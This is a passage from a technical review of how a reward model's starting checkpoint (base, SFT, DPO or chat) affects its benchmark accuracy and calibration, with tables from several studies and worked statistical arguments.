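| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

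Starting from the SFT checkpoint instead of the base raised the average score by 11.3 points. Ahrabian and colleagues report this as a 15.5% gain because they divide by the base checkpoint's score. Nearly all of the gain came from safety, which rose by 20 points, and hard chat (questions with tricks and subtle differences), which rose by 17. The model started from the base checkpoint already scored 93.9 on ordinary chat, so it had little room to improve there.

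The Tülu scores fell after SFT, to 81.6 with the DPO checkpoint and 80.2 with the final one, and the final checkpoint scored lower than the SFT checkpoint in all four categories. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that these later stages may concentrate on aligning the model with human preferences and slightly degrade its other capabilities, but they did not test this.

They found the fall in reasoning surprising, because the last Tülu stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics. They point out that only 31% of the reasoning questions in RewardBench are mathematical and the other 69% test code. This probably explains less of the fall than it seems to, because according to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark's usual scoring weights the mathematics questions to count as much as the code. Most of the fall also came before the reinforcement learning stage. The reasoning score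 dropped from 85.8 to 80.1 at the DPO stage and only from 80.1 to 78.5 at the reinforcement learning stage, where the drop is about the size of the sampling error for a difference on 1,431 questions.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained with SFT and then DPO, scored 83.2, only a point below Tülu SFT. This doesn't fit a simple account in which DPO does harm. Meta hasn't released the intermediate SFT checkpoint, though, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have scored higher. Hermes 3 also went through SFT and then DPO. It had the best hard chat score of the six but scored 5 points below the base on reasoning.

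The Bradley-Terry results are much worse and harder to interpret. The Tülu SFT start scored 62.1, the DPO start 58.6, the final Tülu 58.8 and Llama Instruct 68.7. There is no result for the base. With 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, one epoch is about 106 updates, and the learning rate warms up over the first 20. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry than with regression.

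In those runs, the reward model started from the DPO checkpoint did better on ordinary chat than the one started from the SFT checkpoint (76.5 against 65.4) but worse on hard chat (41.9 against 53.9). Guessing gives 50, so on hard chat the DPO-started model scored the wrong answer higher more often than not. Many hard chat questions pair a plain correct answer with a more attractive wrong one, so a reward model that favors polish would do well on the easy questions and badly on these.

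### A large set of preference pairs

Malik and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss and far more data. They combined about 270,000 pairs from the Tülu project, in which GPT-4o picked the better answer, with about 80,000 pairs that the Skywork team selected from existing datasets. They trained 120 reward models, each for one to three epochs at one of three learning rates. For each starting checkpoint, they reported the run with the best score.

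The comparison first covered post-trained checkpoints, and later added the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B base checkpoints, each with its own hyperparameter sweep. The table leaves out the ties domain because that score partly measures how far apart a reward model places its scores. The last column is the unweighted average of the remaining five domains.

| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Published average | Average without ties |
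|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 final | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 |
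| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 | 70.4 |

In the published averages, Llama Instruct scores 7.9 points higher than the Llama base, and Qwen Instruct scores 5.1 points higher than the Qwen base. Excluding the 102 ties prompts shrinks these gains to 5.1 and 2.7 points. Those prompts therefore account for about a third of Llama's gain from post-training on this benchmark and nearly half of Qwen's.

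Qwen Instruct has the highest published average in the table, half a point above Llama Instruct, but it scores 1.8 points lower than Llama Instruct on the other five domains. A developer who mainly needs the reward model to pick the right answer could reasonably choose either.

Malik and colleagues conclude that capabilities from post-training carry over to the reward model, and their best example is safety. In the Allen Institute's own tests, the Tülu assistants became less safe in the training stages after SFT. The reward models' safety scores also fell, from 89.8 when starting from the SFT checkpoint to 86.0 from the DPO checkpoint and 86.4 from the final one.

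The pattern doesn't hold for Llama Instruct. As an assistant, it had the lowest safety score in the same tests, yet the reward model that started from it scored 89.6 on safety, level with the one that started from Tülu SFT. How often a model refuses harmful requests is evidently a poor guide to how well it will recognize good refusals after reward training. The correct answer to every safety prompt in RewardBench 2 is a refusal, so the score measures how reliably a reward model prefers refusals, but not whether it prefers them too often.

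### Which differences are larger than chance

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of prompts, so some of the difference between two scores is luck. If a reward model would get a share $p$ of all possible prompts right, its score on $n$ of them varies with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The precise instructions domain has 160 prompts, and most scores in it are near 40%, so the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 160} \approx 0.039$, or about 4 points. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error, about 5.5 points, because it combines the errors of both. A gap has to be roughly twice that, or 11 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

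The next table applies the same calculation to every domain.

| Domain | Prompts | Llama base to Tülu SFT | Llama base to Llama Instruct | Qwen base to Qwen Instruct | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +4.8 | about 3 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | +2.6 | +8.2 | +8.2 | about 5.5 |
| Math | 183 | −3.3 | +0.5 | +3.3 | about 5 |
| Safety | 450 | +7.1 | +6.9 | −3.3 | about 2.5 |
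| Focus | 495 | +5.7 | +7.5 | +0.6 | about 2.5 |
| Average of the five | 1,763 | +2.7 | +5.1 | +2.7 | about 1.7 |

In the Llama family, the gains on safety and focus are clearly larger than chance would explain, and so is the average gain for Llama Instruct. The 8.2-point gains on precise instructions look just as large but are well within the margin of error. No Qwen gain is statistically significant on its own, including the 2.7-point average. However, all three averages favor post-training, which together makes a real benefit more likely than any one of them does alone.

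This calculation ignores the fact that both reward models were tested on the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the true error is smaller. On precise instructions, the Llama base start got 58 prompts right and the Llama Instruct start got 71. If the Instruct start gained 20 prompts and lost 7, the difference of 13 would be convincing, because a fair coin rarely splits 27 tosses that unevenly. If it gained 40 and lost 27, the same difference could easily be luck. The difference is convincing if there are fewer than about 44 prompts on which exactly one of the two models is right. Checking this requires the individual results, and the published scores give only the totals.

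RewardBench has more questions, and the standard error of the difference between two of Ahrabian and colleagues' averages is about 1 point. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the 11.3-point gap between the base and SFT starts or the 4.0-point gap between the SFT and final Tülu starts. The 1-point gap between Tülu SFT and Llama Instruct could easily be chance.

Sampling error accounts only for which prompts a benchmark happens to contain. Scores also vary between training runs because of the randomly initialized head and the order of the data. Among the runs that Malik and colleagues list in detail, two pairs have the same starting checkpoint, data, learning rate and number of epochs. The scores within each pair differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points. Two pairs are too few for a good estimate, but they suggest that a one-point difference between single runs is too small to interpret.

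### Whether training after SFT does harm

Ahrabian and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 4 points when they started from the final Tülu checkpoint instead of the SFT checkpoint, while Malik and colleagues found that it rose by half a point. Several differences between their experiments could explain the disagreement.

The most obvious explanation is the amount of data. Malik and colleagues used about 17 times as many pairs as the number of rated answers Ahrabian and colleagues used. More reward training gives the lower layers more chances to undo changes made in the later stages. Malik and colleagues also trained on each dataset separately, so we can compare three dataset sizes. These are the averages without ties.

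| Starting checkpoint | Skywork data (80,000 pairs) | Tülu data (270,000 pairs) | Both (350,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 68.6 | 64.9 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 68.0 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 final | 66.5 | 64.7 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.3 | 69.4 | 72.1 |

With the smallest dataset, the reward model started from the final Tülu checkpoint scores 2.1 points lower than the one started from the SFT checkpoint. The gap is 0.2 points with 270,000 pairs, and with 350,000 the final checkpoint is slightly ahead. This fits the idea that more data removes the harm of starting from the final checkpoint, but the evidence is weak because 2.1 points is little more than one standard error and the datasets differ in content as well as size. The DPO checkpoint had also already been trained on the Tülu pairs, so its reward model was training on them for a second time.

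The amount of training data may also explain the gap between base and SFT starts. Starting from SFT instead of base cut errors by 42% on RewardBench with about 20,000 ratings, but by only 8% on the five domains of RewardBench 2 with 350,000 pairs. The two benchmarks count errors differently, so the exact percentages aren't comparable, but the difference is large. OpenAI's report of similar results from GPT-3 and SFT starts also fits this explanation, as that team had at least 200,000 comparisons.

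The two groups' use of different benchmarks may explain some of their disagreement. Malik and colleagues also ran some of their reward models on the original RewardBench, including one that started from Tülu SFT and one from the final Tülu checkpoint, both trained on the combined data. These two scored about the same on RewardBench 2, at 68.0 and 68.5, but on the original the SFT start scored 85.9 and the final checkpoint 83.7. That 2.2-point lead is roughly half the gap that Ahrabian and colleagues found. Each model was trained only once, with different learning rates and numbers of epochs.

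The two benchmarks can be compared on chat and safety because Malik and colleagues designed the focus domain to improve on hard chat and the new safety domain to improve on the old one. In both studies, scores in these areas were a few points lower when the reward model started from the final Tülu checkpoint instead of the SFT one. Hard chat fell by 5.2 points in one study and focus by 4.1 in the other, while safety fell by 1.4 and 3.4 points, respectively.

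The averages differ because of the remaining categories. RewardBench has a large share of code questions, and its reasoning category accounts for almost half of the 4-point fall in the average. RewardBench 2 has no code domain. On its factuality, precise instructions and mathematics domains, the final Tülu start scored 1 to 4 points higher than the SFT start. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but together they cancel the losses on safety and focus.

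The HelpSteer2 data may explain why reasoning moved so much in the first study. Wang, Dong and their team filtered out prompts containing code because their annotators lacked programming expertise. Reward training on HelpSteer2 therefore includes almost no code, so the model's ability to judge code comes from its starting checkpoint. If DPO made the hidden states slightly less informative about whether a program works, the reward data would not restore that information. This would also account for the poor reasoning score of Hermes 3, though no one has tested it.

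The learning rate can affect a reward model's accuracy more than any stage of post-training. Malik and colleagues ran a full sweep of learning rates and epoch counts on Tülu SFT with the Tülu data, and the published average ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. One reward model that started from the final Tülu checkpoint improved from 64.8 to 68.7 with a second epoch. A checkpoint can look like a bad starting point simply because its best learning rate lies between two values that the developers tried.

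Ahrabian and colleagues searched a finer grid of ten learning rates for each regression model, separately for every checkpoint. Malik and colleagues tried three rates and did most of their early exploration on Tülu SFT. They don't report how many runs are behind each row of the stage table. If they ran Tülu SFT the most, they also had the most chances to find a good setting for it.

Choosing the best run also adds bias, because Malik and colleagues picked it by its score on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they then reported. The highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The two repeated pairs suggest that luck in training gives a run's score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If so, the best of ten runs would score about 1.1 points above the average run, and the best of two about 0.4 points above it. A checkpoint with ten runs would therefore gain about two thirds of a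 point over an equally good one with two.

This bias is far too small to produce the 5-point gap between the Llama base and Llama Instruct, but it is large enough to reorder the three Tülu checkpoints, whose published averages lie within half a point of each other. Ahrabian and colleagues used the validation pairs, not the benchmark, both to pick their Bradley-Terry models by accuracy and to fit the regression weights. But there are only 352 validation pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points when accuracy is near 70%, so they may often have missed the best setting.

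Errors in the benchmark's answers are a less likely cause. Ahrabian and colleagues had three doctoral students each judge 50 RewardBench questions that the team's ten best models most often got wrong. The majority agreed with the benchmark's answer on 98% of them.

The evidence suggests that post-SFT training slightly reduces accuracy on safety and on questions with misleading answers, at least in the Tülu family. It doesn't support a general rule against chat checkpoints. Llama Instruct beat all three Tülu checkpoints in every column of Malik and colleagues' data comparison, so avoiding it because it had been through DPO would have meant losing 2 to 5 points.

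### Why supervised fine-tuning helps

In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, the base start scored 93.9 on ordinary chat, almost the same as the other starts, so its hidden state at the last token carries useful information about quality even after a small amount of reward training. The reward head reads the hidden state at that token, which is unfamiliar to the base checkpoint. This may contribute to the checkpoint's weakness, but if it were the main problem, it should lower accuracy on every kind of comparison.

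The large gains were specific to safety and hard chat. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute them to post-training data with many examples of safe behavior and complex conversation. SFT would then supply what the reward data lack. More than 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, which were unlikely to include many harmful requests, and the guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content. A reward model can learn little from such data about when to refuse. The Tülu SFT mixture contained safety examples, and a model trained on such examples can encode the difference between a sensible refusal and an unhelpful one before reward training starts.

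The results with more data are consistent with this. Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork pairs particularly helped safety and focus. The Tülu SFT start scored 81.1 on safety with the Tülu pairs alone and 88.0 with the Skywork pairs alone. With both sets, even the Llama base start reached 82.7, and its safety deficit fell from 20 points to 7.

Practice at answering may matter as well. To write a good reply, an SFT checkpoint has to keep track of what the prompt asked for throughout. Focus questions require the same skill for judging replies, because the wrong answers are fluent replies to a slightly different prompt. For example, a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one wrong answer describes the long-term effects of the bombings on the environment. A base checkpoint has learned to predict plausible text, and all four answers are plausible,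 so it would probably start out less sensitive to the mismatch. Both studies found SFT gains on this kind of question.

Mathematics is an exception that supports the same view. In the Llama family, no post-trained start beat the base on math by more than 1.6 points, and the Tülu SFT start was 3.3 points worse. Checking a calculation requires knowledge that comes mostly from pretraining, and these forms of post-training seem to have added little such knowledge that a reward model could use. The last Tülu stage did train on mathematics, but the math score fell from 62.8 to 61.7.

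Neither study separates these causes. Doing so would take, for example, several SFT checkpoints that differ only in whether their training examples include refusals.

### Model family and size

Changing the model family of the starting checkpoint can matter about as much as changing its training stage. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models from ten publishers, with 0.5 to 10 billion weights, and compared them with the Llama model in the same size group. They report that the best alternative outperformed the Llama model by 3% to 14%.

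The full results show that these figures are differences in points. The 14-point gap at the top of the range is between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B in the Bradley-Terry runs. Both are in the group below 3 billion weights, but Gemma has more than twice as many weights as Llama, so the gap does not reflect family alone. Among the models with 6 billion weights or more, trained with the more stable regression method, Gemma 2 9B scored highest at 88.1, which is 4.9 points above Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 86.5, which is 3.3 points above the same Llama model.

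In the same experiment, Llama Instruct scored 10.3 points higher than the Llama base, about twice the gain from switching from Llama to the best family of similar size. But some chat models did slightly worse than the Llama base, which scored 72.9. Yi 6B Chat scored 72.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 Small 72.4.

With more reward data, model family affects a reward model's scores in individual categories more than its average score. In Malik and colleagues' table, the reward model started from Qwen Instruct leads the one started from Llama Instruct by 9.9 points on math, about two standard errors, and trails it by 9.8 on safety and 9.3 on focus, about four standard errors each. Malik and colleagues connect the math result with the strength of the Qwen Instruct assistants. Most of the math advantage existed before post-training, since the reward model started from Qwen base led the one started from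 Llama base by 7.1 points. It probably comes from Alibaba's pretraining data.

Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to predict which checkpoints make good reward models without training them all. Scores on many standard language model tests had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward model accuracy. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool models. A statistical model that combined two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of weights was better at identifying the top candidates. Adding estimates of the pretraining data reduced its average error from 3.2 to 1.7 points, but with only 40 models, a few extra inputs can improve a fit by chance.

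Predictors like these work for comparing model families but can be wrong about checkpoints within the same family. The final Tülu checkpoint follows instructions much better than the SFT checkpoint, but the reward model trained from it did worse on RewardBench. A developer choosing between stages of the same family would do better to train a reward model from each and compare the results than to rely on the assistants' test scores.

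### Larger models and a judge for mathematics

Both controlled studies tested base checkpoints with only seven or eight billion parameters, and the training stage of the starting checkpoint may have less effect in larger models. Two of NVIDIA's 70B reward models provide some evidence on this, because NVIDIA trained both on the same five attributes that Ahrabian and colleagues used.

On RewardBench, the reward model trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained from the Llama 3 70B base. At 8B, the gap between the Instruct and base starts was 10.3 points. On safety, the gap was 1.2 points at 70B and almost 20 at 8B. The 70B checkpoints come from different Llama releases, so their gap mixes the effects of training stage and release. Still, the reward model from the 70B base did well on safety after training on the same ratings. A large enough model seems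 to learn from pretraining what the 8B base lacked.

The kind of post-training also matters at 70B. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the combined data, starting from Tülu 3 70B SFT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which share a base checkpoint. The models scored 72.2 and 76.1. Without ties, they scored 70.0 and 73.6, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 at 8B. Model size made surprisingly little difference by comparison. On the five domains, going from 8B to 70B added 1.5 points for Llama Instruct and 0.3 for Tülu SFT.

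*Libra* (2025) used Qwen 2.5 32B to build a reward model for mathematics that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It normally fine-tuned the base checkpoint on reasoning examples from another model and then applied reinforcement learning. In one experiment, it skipped the fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base checkpoint, with a prompt that encouraged the model to think.

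Accuracy on the team's own test, Libra Bench, rose steadily from both starting checkpoints and leveled off after about 400 to 500 steps. The judge that started from the base checkpoint reached 68.9, higher than many proprietary models. A base checkpoint can become a strong judge of mathematics without SFT, at least at this size. This setting suits a base checkpoint unusually well, because Qwen's base models are already strong at mathematics, and math was also the domain where the Llama family gained least from post-training in Malik and colleagues' results.

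## Calibration from different starting checkpoints

Accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher, regardless of the size of the gap. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people prefer those answers. For example, among all the pairs in which it gives one answer an 80% chance of winning, people should prefer that answer 80% of the time. If they prefer it only 65% of the time, the model is overconfident.

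### Measuring the error

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|.$$

Suppose a reward model is 90% confident on 100 pairs and gets 75 of them right, and is 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the pairs, so the expected calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$.

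Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that this calculation goes wrong with preference data if the confidence is the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer, which is the obvious choice. Whenever that probability is above one half, the model has ordered the pair correctly, so every bin above one half is 100% accurate by construction. They instead enter each pair twice, once in each order, and measure how often the first answer is the chosen one.

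Two reward models can have the same accuracy but different calibration. The pair from earlier, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, gives the higher-scoring answer a 69% chance of being preferred. Doubling every score raises the difference to 1.6 and the chance to 83%. No pair changes order, so accuracy stays the same and best-of-N sampling picks the same answers. But if people prefer the higher-scoring answer in 69% of such pairs, the original model is calibrated on them and the doubled one overestimates the chance by 14 points. Doubling also affects PPO, because it makes the reward larger relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

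The Bradley-Terry loss discourages inflated score differences. When people agree 69% of the time, the average loss is 0.62 at a difference of 0.8 and 0.68 at 1.6. This effect weakens once a network has memorized its training pairs, because it then ranks them all correctly and the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, from 0.37 at a difference of 0.8 to 0.02 at 4. The model is then too confident on pairs it hasn't seen.

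A low calibration error doesn't prove that a reward model is good. Shen and colleagues note that a model can reach zero error by always predicting the average label, which here is 50% for every pair. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a reward model is 80% confident on equal numbers of mathematics and style pairs, and gets 95% of the mathematics pairs and 65% of the style pairs right, the bin shows no error.

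### The Ties domain

Malik and colleagues describe the ties domain of RewardBench 2 as a test of whether a reward model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. Each prompt in the domain has several correct answers. Their example is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score is a weighted mix of two tests. The accuracy test requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. The margin test requires the gap between right and wrong answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. If red scores 2.0, green 1.0 and pink, which is wrong, 0.5, the scores pass the accuracy test but fail the margin test, because red and green are 1.0 apart while green and pink are only 0.5 apart. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward from switching its answer from green to red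 than from pink to green. Malik and colleagues included the margin test so that reinforcement learning pushes harder towards correct answers than towards one particular correct answer.

The table gives the Ties scores for the best run from each starting checkpoint and dataset.

| Starting checkpoint | Skywork data | Tülu data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | – | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 57.5 | 56.1 | 60.6 |
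| Tülu 3 DPO | 56.0 | 49.1 | 64.0 |
| Tülu 3 final | 59.0 | 51.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.1 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | – | – | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 56.0 | 62.4 | 87.6 |

With 102 prompts, the standard error is at most about 5 points for one score and about 7 for the difference between two. The 22-point gap between the Llama base and Llama Instruct is therefore real, and the 16.5-point gap between the two Qwen starts most likely is too. The three Tülu starts are indistinguishable, and none is clearly better than the base. Meta's post-training improved the score much more than the Allen Institute's recipe did.

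The reward data matters at least as much as the starting checkpoint. Reward models started from Qwen Instruct score from 56.0 to 87.6 on Ties depending on the data, and those trained on either dataset alone score lower than the one started from the Qwen base and trained on both. The 87.6 may be partly luck, because choosing the best run by its overall average favors runs that happened to do well on Ties, where scores vary a lot. Larger models also do better, with the Ties score rising from 60.6 at 8B to 83.1 at 70B for Tülu SFT and from 76.4 to 88.3 for Llama Instruct.

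Ties scores also changed with training length when Malik and colleagues trained some reward models for one, two and three epochs, all from post-trained checkpoints.

| Starting checkpoint and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data | 0.000001 | 45.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 58.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data | 0.00002 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
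| Tülu 3 SFT, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 53.7 | 57.5 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 47.5 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

A second epoch raised the score in four of the five settings. A third raised it further only for Tülu SFT on the Tülu data at the two lower learning rates, and at the highest rate each extra epoch lowered it. Most of these changes are smaller than the sampling error, but the full range for Tülu SFT on the Tülu data, 31.1 to 58.2, exceeds both the sampling error and the gap between the Llama base and Llama Instruct. The third epoch never improved the overall average, so Malik and colleagues dropped it from their other runs.

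Neither test measures calibration error, because both compare one score gap with another. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the result of either test, but the same change turned 69% into 83% above. Suppose one reward model gives red 5, green 2 and pink −2, and another gives 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2. Both models pass the two tests, but the first gives green a 98% chance of beating pink and the second gives it 60%. The first model also gives red a 95% chance of beating green, although neither answer is better.

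The results show that reward models trained from Llama Instruct and Qwen Instruct favor correctness over arbitrary preference more strongly than those trained from the matching base checkpoints. This is useful, but a developer still can't tell from it whether 90% predictions from any of these models are right about 90% of the time.

### Calibration error in trained reward models

There appears to be no published measurement of calibration error for reward models that differ only in starting from a base, SFT or chat checkpoint. The closest study covers many reward models but doesn't group them by starting checkpoint. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties subset. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, to turn the scores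 of the four answers to each prompt into probabilities that add up to one. With scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, for example, the top answer gets 43%. They pooled the probabilities from all prompts, sorted them into ten bins and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often those answers were correct.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest on focus and safety and weakest on mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness on focus and safety questions is more a matter of degree, which confidence can track, while a small calculation error makes the whole answer wrong.

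The chat starts were more accurate than the base starts, so they should also be better calibrated if accuracy and calibration go together within one model family as they do across the leaderboard. This is a guess, because the leaderboard mixes sizes, families and datasets, and any of these could produce the correlation. Thies and colleagues name only the ten best-calibrated models. Running their calculation on the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from the Llama and Qwen checkpoints would take little compute and would show whether the chat starts are better calibrated.

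Shen and colleagues trained reward models from both Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, but their calibration diagram covers only the chat start, so it can't be used to compare the two. They report a calibration error of 0.183 on RewardBench for reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-made preferences. The error fell to 0.086 when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs, which pulled the predicted probabilities towards one half. Because lower confidence reduced the error, the original model was probably overconfident.

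The noise experiment compares base and chat checkpoints, but on accuracy rather than calibration. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward model started from the Llama 2 base kept 79% of its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the one started from Llama 2 Chat kept 93%. On a dataset of safety preferences, they kept 85% and 91%, respectively. The two were about equal on UltraFeedback, and the model started from the base was slightly ahead on preferences from a public chatbot arena. Llama 2 Chat had already trained on part of the Anthropic data, which may explain why the gap was largest there.

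An older result favors base checkpoints, but its contrast with Shen and colleagues' result can't be attributed to the starting checkpoint. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic started from base checkpoints, trained them first on public comparisons, and plotted the resulting reward models' accuracy against the difference in scores. The models then trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. But Anthropic tested its models on the same kind of data it had trained them on, while Shen and colleagues tested on a benchmark unlike the training data, which usually makes calibration worse.

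Reward models that start from base checkpoints can also be overconfident. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on five human preference datasets, starting from Llama 2 7B and from Pythia, a family of language models without post-training. Ordinary training on a mixture of datasets that reflect different tastes tended to produce extreme scores and high calibration errors. They reduced the error by reweighting the datasets during training. So if a reward model that started from a chat checkpoint is overconfident, that is only weak evidence that the chat checkpoint was the cause.

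The more recent *RewardUQ* (2026) measures calibration error in reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. Some of these started from Qwen 3 models and others from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The study tunes the choice of model family along with settings such as the learning rate, and ranks only configurations with a calibration error below 0.05. This finds reasonably calibrated reward models but doesn't show which starting checkpoints tend to produce them.

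Reward training itself can change calibration error a lot. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error on RewardBench of 26.7% for a Qwen 2.5 32B baseline, 10.6% for a 32B model trained with the paper's method and 5.2% for an extended version. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 81% and then 91%. The paper groups scores into bad, normal and good before computing the error, so its figures aren't comparable with errors computed on pairs.

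### Whether a chat model's miscalibration carries over

A base checkpoint is arguably the safer start, because pretraining rewards calibrated next-token probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry loss does for pairs, and does so over an enormous amount of text. Post-training then pushes the model towards answers that people like, without the same pressure to stay calibrated. If the resulting loss of calibration lies in the weights that a reward model inherits, the reward model might be overconfident too.

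The harm that post-training does to language models' calibration is well documented. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions and found that the two matched closely after pretraining but less well after post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022, Anthropic) also found poor calibration in models trained with RLHF. Dividing the scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, called a temperature, mostly fixed it.

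*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that calibration on multiple-choice questions became significantly worse on many measures after instruction tuning. The probabilities that models gave to the answer options were well calibrated for most models, but for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. On open-ended questions, instruction tuning seems to have improved some measures. The harm therefore depends on the model and on how its confidence is measured.

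The main weakness of this argument is that reward models express confidence differently. The measurements above use token probabilities, which come from the output layer that the reward head replaces. The length of the head's vector $w$ sets the scale of the scores, and it is learned from preference data. If a chat model's main fault is a wrong scale, as the success of a single temperature suggests, reward training can correct it. The two kinds of probability also refer to different events. A model may be well calibrated about whether its own exam answers are right and poorly calibrated about which of two replies people will prefer.

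The hidden states carry over from the starting checkpoint, and they could cause a subtler problem. Post-training might make polished and plain answers very easy to tell apart in the hidden states but do little to separate true answers from false ones. A head trained on a small dataset might then be overconfident on pairs that differ in polish, because it gives them large reward gaps, and underconfident on pairs that differ in truth, because it gives them small ones. Rescaling the rewards would not fix both errors, since it widens or narrows all the gaps together.

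Repeated data may also make the reward model overconfident. The Tülu DPO checkpoint has already trained on the Tülu pairs, so its hidden states may separate those pairs more cleanly than new ones, and the head would then learn more confidence than new pairs justify. Shen and colleagues expect a preference dataset to be less useful for reward training if the starting model has already been through RLHF on it. In the Ties results, the DPO start did 7 points worse than the SFT start on the Tülu data and 1.5 points worse on the Skywork data. That fits this explanation, but 7 points is only about one standard error, and Ties measures calibration only indirectly.

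There is also some evidence that poor initial calibration need not last. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) covers process reward models, which estimate after each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solution or the problems were harder. The model built on Qwen was poorly calibrated at first, but after fine-tuning for calibration it did better than the other two in the comparison. Unlike ordinary reward training, this fine-tuning directly targeted calibration.

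A developer can use temperature scaling to test whether reward models inherit miscalibration from their starting checkpoints. After training a reward model from each checkpoint, they would fit one number per model on held-out pairs, divide the model's scores by it, and recompute the calibration errors. If a difference between the models disappears, it was only a matter of scale and is easy to fix. Any difference that remains comes from confidence that is uneven across kinds of pairs. There is reason to expect some unevenness from any starting checkpoint. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a different sense of calibration, in which an answer's score should match its rank among 100 sampled answers to the same prompt. In that sense, a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data was miscalibrated on most of ten test prompts, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt.

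## Style preferences carried over from post-training

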